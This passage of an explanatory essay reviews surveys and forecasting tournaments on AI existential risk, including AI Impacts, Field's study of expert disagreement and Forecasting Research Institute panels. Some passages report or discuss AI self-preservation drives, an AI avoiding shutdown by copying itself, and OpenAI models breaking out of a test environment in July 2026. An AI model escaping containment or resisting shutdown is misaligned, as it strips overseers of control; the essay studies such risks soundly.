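The researchers' answers about timing were more inconsistent. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Three years after the survey, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician had found by guiding AI models. The researchers had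 underestimated AI, which doesn't support the sceptics, but their mistake is a reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk, which could be too high or too low.

Grace accepts that the survey answers are rough guesses but argues, correctly, that they still refute the belief that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

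Researchers were more doubtful that AI would seek power. The survey listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Most respondents (55%) also said that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, and the date by which researchers expected machines to beat people at every task moved 13 years closer. But the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median estimate stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. So researchers can become much more confident that AI will become very capable, the first step of the argument for existential risk, without becoming more pessimistic about the rest. Still, the share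 who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

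This is a fair criticism of the question about five outcomes, since a person who thinks such machines are impossible can't say so in answering it. But the three versions of the other question don't contain the assumption, and they produced higher figures, so the assumption can't explain why researchers' estimates are as high as they are.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and points out that nobody asked them to back up their predictions. The survey took about 15 minutes and covered many other subjects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, objected that the questions didn't say how extinction would happen. The RAND team had to examine nuclear war, pandemics and geoengineering separately and reached a different conclusion about each, but a survey respondent may have given a probability without considering any of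 them.

Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics stay away and leave the worried to answer. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of the people who didn't reply had objections of this kind. Suppose every one of them would have put the risk at zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The objectors would make up about 8.5% of everyone the team reached. On the question about five outcomes, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad ones less than 5%. Adding the objectors would raise that to

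0.085 + 0.915 × 0.42 ≈ 47%

and the median would still be 5%.

That calculation assumes that the other non-respondents hold typical views, which nobody can check directly. The best evidence for this assumption comes from respondents who had hardly considered the subject, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI. Grace's team asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

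Survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Each person answered only once, so their answers can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funders have supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace replies that much of the money went to paying respondents, to make the sample less biased. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

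### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked people who had posted papers on AI an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 completed surveys and sorted the written answers by hand into 51 categories.

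In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, about 3% named existential risk as a worry. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term.

Their result is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because one survey asked how likely a catastrophe is and the other asked what worries people most. A researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5% and still answer "misinformation", which is already happening. The 3% for existential risk also depends on how finely the team divided the answers, with separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Together, these five categories would come to as much as 12%, more than any single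 category on the list. But other categories could be merged too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

The survey left AGI undefined, and 51% of respondents agreed that it is inevitable while 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), and less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%). This is what one would expect if many sceptics reject the first step of the argument for existential risk, that AGI will be built.

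The London sample is larger than the AI Impacts sample but probably less representative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only the responses that were analysed, and criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for not reporting any effort to measure how non-respondents differed.

A survey for the AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research dealt more directly with capability. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of its 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this figure, which shows that many researchers share LeCun's doubts about scaling. But because it concerns only current approaches, someone could agree with the majority and still expect a new method to produce AGI within a few years, as LeCun himself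 hopes world models will help to do. The survey also predates the mathematical proofs of 2026, which might have changed some minds.

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center found this in 2025 when it compared 1,013 AI experts with the general public. Both groups wanted more regulation. In the London survey, only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier government survey. But people who expect large benefits don't necessarily think extinction is unlikely. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

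### Opinion since 2023

Most of these answers are at least two years old, and there are signs that views have changed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

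Researchers seem especially worried about AI that automates AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers sought a range of opinion, but they chose people who were from leading laboratories or had published on the subject, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole profession.

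In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatures are evidence that the concern isn't limited to outsiders, but they don't show what share of the companies' employees agree, and a person could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely.

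The public was uneasy too. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control.

### Tools and agents

None of these surveys explains why people with similar training disagree so much. Severin Field (2025) looked for reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by examining which beliefs experts tend to hold together and how well they know the arguments.

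Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those he contacted had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship where he was working. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most from the fellowship. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

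Field based his nine statements on 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had presented AI experts with the case for existential risk. He had the language model Claude extract the experts' objections, then turned the most common ones into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shortens the statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
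|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
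| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out on most of these, but there were very few of them. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so it seems only seven people answered. The industry averages are likewise consistent with fourteen respondents. One more unworried safety researcher could have changed that group's averages considerably.

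The groups differed most over the off switch and whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They differed much less over whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, though one might expect that question to divide them. Academics and people in industry were mildly inclined to think AI will develop one. Apparently many of them expect this drive but think people could cope with it.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that others overstate the risk. People in the second expected self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon were also more likely to agree that people can turn AIs off, averaging 3.4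 on that statement, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

These clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is a sensible position, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to warrant concern.

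It is also unclear whether the outlook leads to the particular beliefs or follows from them. Someone might see AI as a tool and conclude that it can be switched off, or might conclude from experience that real systems are easy to switch off and therefore come to see them as tools.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, compared with 63% for instrumental convergence and 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors). Coherent extrapolated volition was the least known. It is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

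In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, about 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term. This result is easy to misquote because the paper's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" the concept.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Based on these results, Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

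The evidence for this is thin. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other:

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the differences in whether people think the risks are overstated. The sample had at most 111 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly zero.

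The safety researchers may be responsible for much of even that small correlation. They averaged about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether the risks are overstated, or 1.4 standard deviations. Suppose they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on familiarity, which seems likely for people who study the subject. If they made up 8% of those who answered, the gap between them and the rest would by itself produce a correlation of roughly

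−(0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × 1.5) ≈ −0.15

even if familiarity made no difference at all among academics or among people in industry. Field could test this by leaving the safety researchers out and recalculating.

The off-switch result looks a little more reliable. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn an AI off. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, still only half the 41% among people unfamiliar with scalable oversight. But this comparison depends on the answers of four people.

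Asking whether researchers know a term is also a poor way to test whether they know the argument. Only a fifth of respondents knew the phrase "instrumental convergence" well, but half expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation and control drives, which is close to what the argument predicts. Others may have met the argument through Russell's coffee robot example and rejected it without learning its name.

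Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with technical ideas in machine learning. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that these respondents worry because they don't understand how the systems work, but the evidence would be about as weak.

In a more direct test, Field gave each person one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings: one by Russell about alignment, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

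If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation should reduce it, so this result counts against Field's suggestion, but only slightly. The reading took less than five minutes, and 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, so only a fairly large effect would have shown up.

### Ignorance, selection and considered rejection

There are at least three reasons why people who know the safety literature might worry more than people who don't. Field favours the explanation that sceptics haven't met the arguments and would worry more if they had. There may also be a selection effect, in which people who are already worried read the literature and become safety researchers. Finally, some sceptics may have understood the arguments, found them unconvincing and stopped reading, in which case their unfamiliarity with later ideas would be a result of their scepticism.

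Selection can produce large differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 16.2% on a similar question. The main reason for the gap is probably that worried people are more likely to attend such an event, though the wording wasn't identical and the questions were asked two years apart. Applying for a fellowship in AI safety takes much more commitment than attending a talk, so selection there is probably at least as strong.

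Some sceptics have clearly considered the arguments for AI risk and rejected them. Thorstad has written a detailed critique of instrumental convergence, and LeCun argued about it at length with Russell. Some of Field's respondents also gave reasons. One wrote that "intelligence and autonomy are orthogonal" and that language models have no motivations. Another complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a trend, and that the same logic would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. These people may be wrong, but a list of definitions wouldn't change their minds. Nobody knows how many of the less vocal sceptics have reasons this specific.

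Better data could distinguish between the three explanations. To test for ignorance, researchers could give a random half of a large group of machine-learning engineers a course of several weeks on the arguments for AI risk, check that they had understood it, and compare the two halves' views a year later. If ignorance explains most scepticism, the half who took the course should be clearly more worried. The course would have to include the best replies to those arguments; otherwise the experiment would only measure how persuasive one side is.

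Researchers could test for selection by recording people's estimates of AI risk before they apply to safety programmes, then following both those who get in and those who narrowly miss. If applicants were already far more worried than their classmates, and those admitted changed their estimates no more than those who narrowly missed, then the programmes mostly attract people who are already worried and do little to increase their concern. Tracking people who leave the field would also help, since surveys of safety researchers miss those who become sceptics and leave.

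The simplest way to test whether sceptics have considered the case for existential risk before rejecting it is to ask them to write it out, mix their versions with ones by people who believe it, and see whether believers can tell which is which. A sceptic whose version believers can't pick out must know the argument. It would be worth giving the same kind of test to people who are worried about AI, who should be able to state the case for scepticism.

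## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

Survey respondents don't have to defend their estimates of extinction risk. By contrast, in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, brought specialists together with superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It gave them months to argue and offered prize money for doing it well.

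### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. After that, the organisers merged the groups, and everyone debated and forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages and treats the results as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe, while acknowledging that they could be wrong.

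It is hard to pay people for accuracy about the year 2100, so the organisers also rewarded explanations that could persuade others and used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. To do well, a sceptic has to understand how a worried person thinks, and vice versa, but the scores don't show which of them is right.

These were the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction:

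| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| General public, surveyed separately | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

Tournament participants also estimated the risk of catastrophes, meaning events that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported medians of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters for catastrophes from any cause. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%.

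The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100. The ratio was probably larger for 2030 because the superforecasters thought very capable AI was a long way off. They gave only about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, and nuclear experts thought it far more probable. The nuclear experts' worry doesn't come only from closeness to their subject, because the 15 participants who specialised in existential risk in general gave much the same answers about nuclear war as the 14 nuclear experts. Recruitment may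 explain some of the gap between experts and superforecasters, since 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that makes preventing extinction a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

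### What a median hides

The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, but their individual answers varied enormously. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Roughly half of the answers were so low that they look like zero on an ordinary graph, but even these differed from each other by many factors of ten.

The AI experts' answers were less scattered. Apart from two much lower ones, they ranged fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 differed more, by around ten orders of magnitude. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians for 2100 is tiny compared with the disagreement within either group, so being an AI expert only weakly predicts how worried someone is.

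The median may also be the wrong number for deciding what to do. Suppose five equally credible forecasters put the risk at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.38%, 5% and 30%. The median is 0.38%, but the mean is

(0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.38 + 5 + 30) / 5 ≈ 7.1%

A government that had no idea which of the five to believe should act as if the risk were about 7%, the mean of their estimates. But nearly all of that 7% comes from one person's estimate, and if that person is overconfident, the mean is badly wrong. The median protects against this because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme answers are from the rest.

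Very small probabilities are also difficult to express. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters probably have steadier opinions, but nobody has much practice with such small numbers. Checking whether a forecaster's one-in-a-million events happen that often would require scoring millions of them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve soon and involve much less extreme probabilities.

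### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

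They recruited 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

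| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point fall in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because the release of GPT-4 had made politicians and the public pay more attention to the danger.

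The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This is better evidence than Field's survey on whether sceptics are merely ignorant of the case for concern, because these sceptics had spent two working weeks on it, could state it and still weren't persuaded. But they were a small and unusual group, and typical machine-learning researchers might react differently.

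The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. It left out permanent disempowerment that most people survive. The team had considered a broader definition but couldn't find wording precise enough to judge. Anyone who thinks a takeover would probably leave survivors would therefore give a lower probability in this study than for existential risk as a whole.

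### Questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change what people believed about 2100. A consistent forecaster can't expect a crux to move them in one direction, because today's estimate is already an average over the possible answers:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

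Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring development, which would cut the estimate to 6.2%. Without it, the estimate would rise to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might have a crux with a 20% chance of bad news. Bad news would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. Questions like these are 5–10% as informative as an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, and at least half of each group had a question that informative. The sceptic would still be less worried after bad news than the concerned person after good news.

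One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned said several more years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. Yet the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

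The question's wording is also open to dispute. An AI might count as avoiding shutdown if it paid several cloud companies to run spare copies, so that it could survive losing one of them, or if it broke into secure private data centres, which would be much harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Sceptics had asked for real events of this sort, but breaking out is not enough to settle this question.

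Many of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI being caught seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on many ordinary capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, although people often argue about both.

Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. This may be deference, but the researchers think it more likely that people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either way, a group's views can stay the same for a long time while everyone in it waits for someone else to change their mind first.

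### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction through AI, whether deliberate or accidental, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

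Both changes to the question bring the answers together. A longer period helps because the sceptics spread the danger over the whole millennium, while the concerned expect most of it before 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30% chance over 1,000 years would imply this chance over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100:

1 − 0.70^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

The sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe this century at 0.12%, more than 20 times lower. The rest of the difference must come from the milder outcomes on the longer list and from the sceptics' belief that the danger will start low and grow. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Not everyone would regret that change, since it could include people relying on AI advisers that serve them faithfully.

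The sceptics expected AI to advance about as far as the concerned did. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of mental work, and the concerned gave 88%. Some sceptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need humans, or that to do severe harm, AI would also need physical abilities. They also thought that killing everyone would remain hard, that AI would rarely develop goals leading to extinction, and that society would respond to the danger better than the concerned expected.

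These disagreements arose because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and eight weeks of discussion gave neither side a reason to change its own.

The agreement about the next thousand years is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can reliably forecast the year 3000, as participants on both sides said. But it does show that people who assign a low probability to catastrophe this century can still be quite worried. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

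### Scoring the short-term forecasts

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, counting each part of a question separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, everyone underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more than experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
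|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Someone who initially trusted both groups equally about AI progress, and who treated the four results as a single surprise with the average probabilities, would now favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. Treating the results as four independent surprises would multiply the ratios and give about 65 to 1. That is far too high, because the same unexpected improvement in language models caused all four. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer 2.5 to 1.

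The experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to expect slow change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate here than on AI.

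Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a separate survey about 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue.

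The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risk. Among superforecasters and experts, the correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the less accurate ones. Members of the public were the only group in which better forecasters gave lower estimates of existential risk. This may just mean that people who answered carefully did better on the easy questions and also avoided wild answers to the hard ones.

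One reason for the missing correlation is that concerned and sceptical experts made very similar predictions on the short-term questions, so the outcomes could not favour either side. The questions that have resolved also cover only a small part of the argument. Accurately forecasting an AI system's mathematics score is evidence that someone can judge how fast AI becomes capable, but it is hardly evidence about what a capable system would aim for or whether people could stop it.

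Suppose the sceptics of 2023 took the lesson about AI progress to heart and became certain that AI would surpass people at mental work by 2100. They had already put the chance at 90%. If every catastrophe they feared depended on such AI, their estimate would rise only slightly:

0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

Nearly all of the sceptics' disagreement with the concerned group would remain. An earlier arrival date could matter more, because a sceptic who expected such machines in 2035 instead of 2085 would have to allow for 50 more years in which something could go wrong before 2100. So the superforecasters' errors on AI are a good reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk somewhat, but not to replace it with the experts' estimate.

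More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that will be strong evidence against the superforecasters' judgment about timing. Otherwise, both groups will have been broadly right, and the result will provide little evidence about which forecasts better.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

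Because a tournament records opinion at only one moment, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in the summer of 2025, with monthly surveys for three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, covers 339 experts. About half of the variation in their pooled forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

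By the spring of 2026, superforecasters' expectations for AI had largely caught up with experts' and on some questions exceeded them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The same survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

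The panel may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In a survey that opened on 20 April, members predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

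A survey in May and June 2026 asked about catastrophes on the same scale as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' medians for two scenarios, one where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures that assume neither scenario.

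| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall figure of 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, and less than half what a group of leading AI models now forecasts for the same question. The difference from 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the newer panel is larger and includes many people who don't specialise in AI, and no comparable panel answered the question in both years.

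The median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high when AI progress is assumed to be rapid. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, researchers' median estimate of an extremely bad outcome did not change when their timelines shortened. People may accept that faster progress is more dangerous when a question links the two, yet not revise their view of the danger when they hear that AI is moving faster. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert thinks a catastrophe this century is unlikely. Panel members agreed that speed leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

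The wording of one early question caused trouble. It asked what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the two can differ even for a perfect reasoner. Someone might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens but 10% to report it wrongly if it doesn't. That person should answer

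0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. The catastrophe figures don't have this problem, because they come from a survey in which respondents were asked for the probability directly.

The panel also forecast a much more likely event, one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, the median expert 62% and the public only 35%. Superforecasters can therefore be more worried than experts about AI accidents. Assuming such an event happens, both groups see an even chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expect the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. How governments respond will be the first good test of whether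 smaller disasters lead to protection against larger ones.

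## How specialists judge questions outside their own field

Forecasting tournaments can score experts only on questions that resolve soon. Psychologists have studied the related problem of how well experts judge questions outside their field. None of the studies below was about AI risk, so applying them to it takes some guesswork. Their lessons hold for worried experts as much as for sceptics.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

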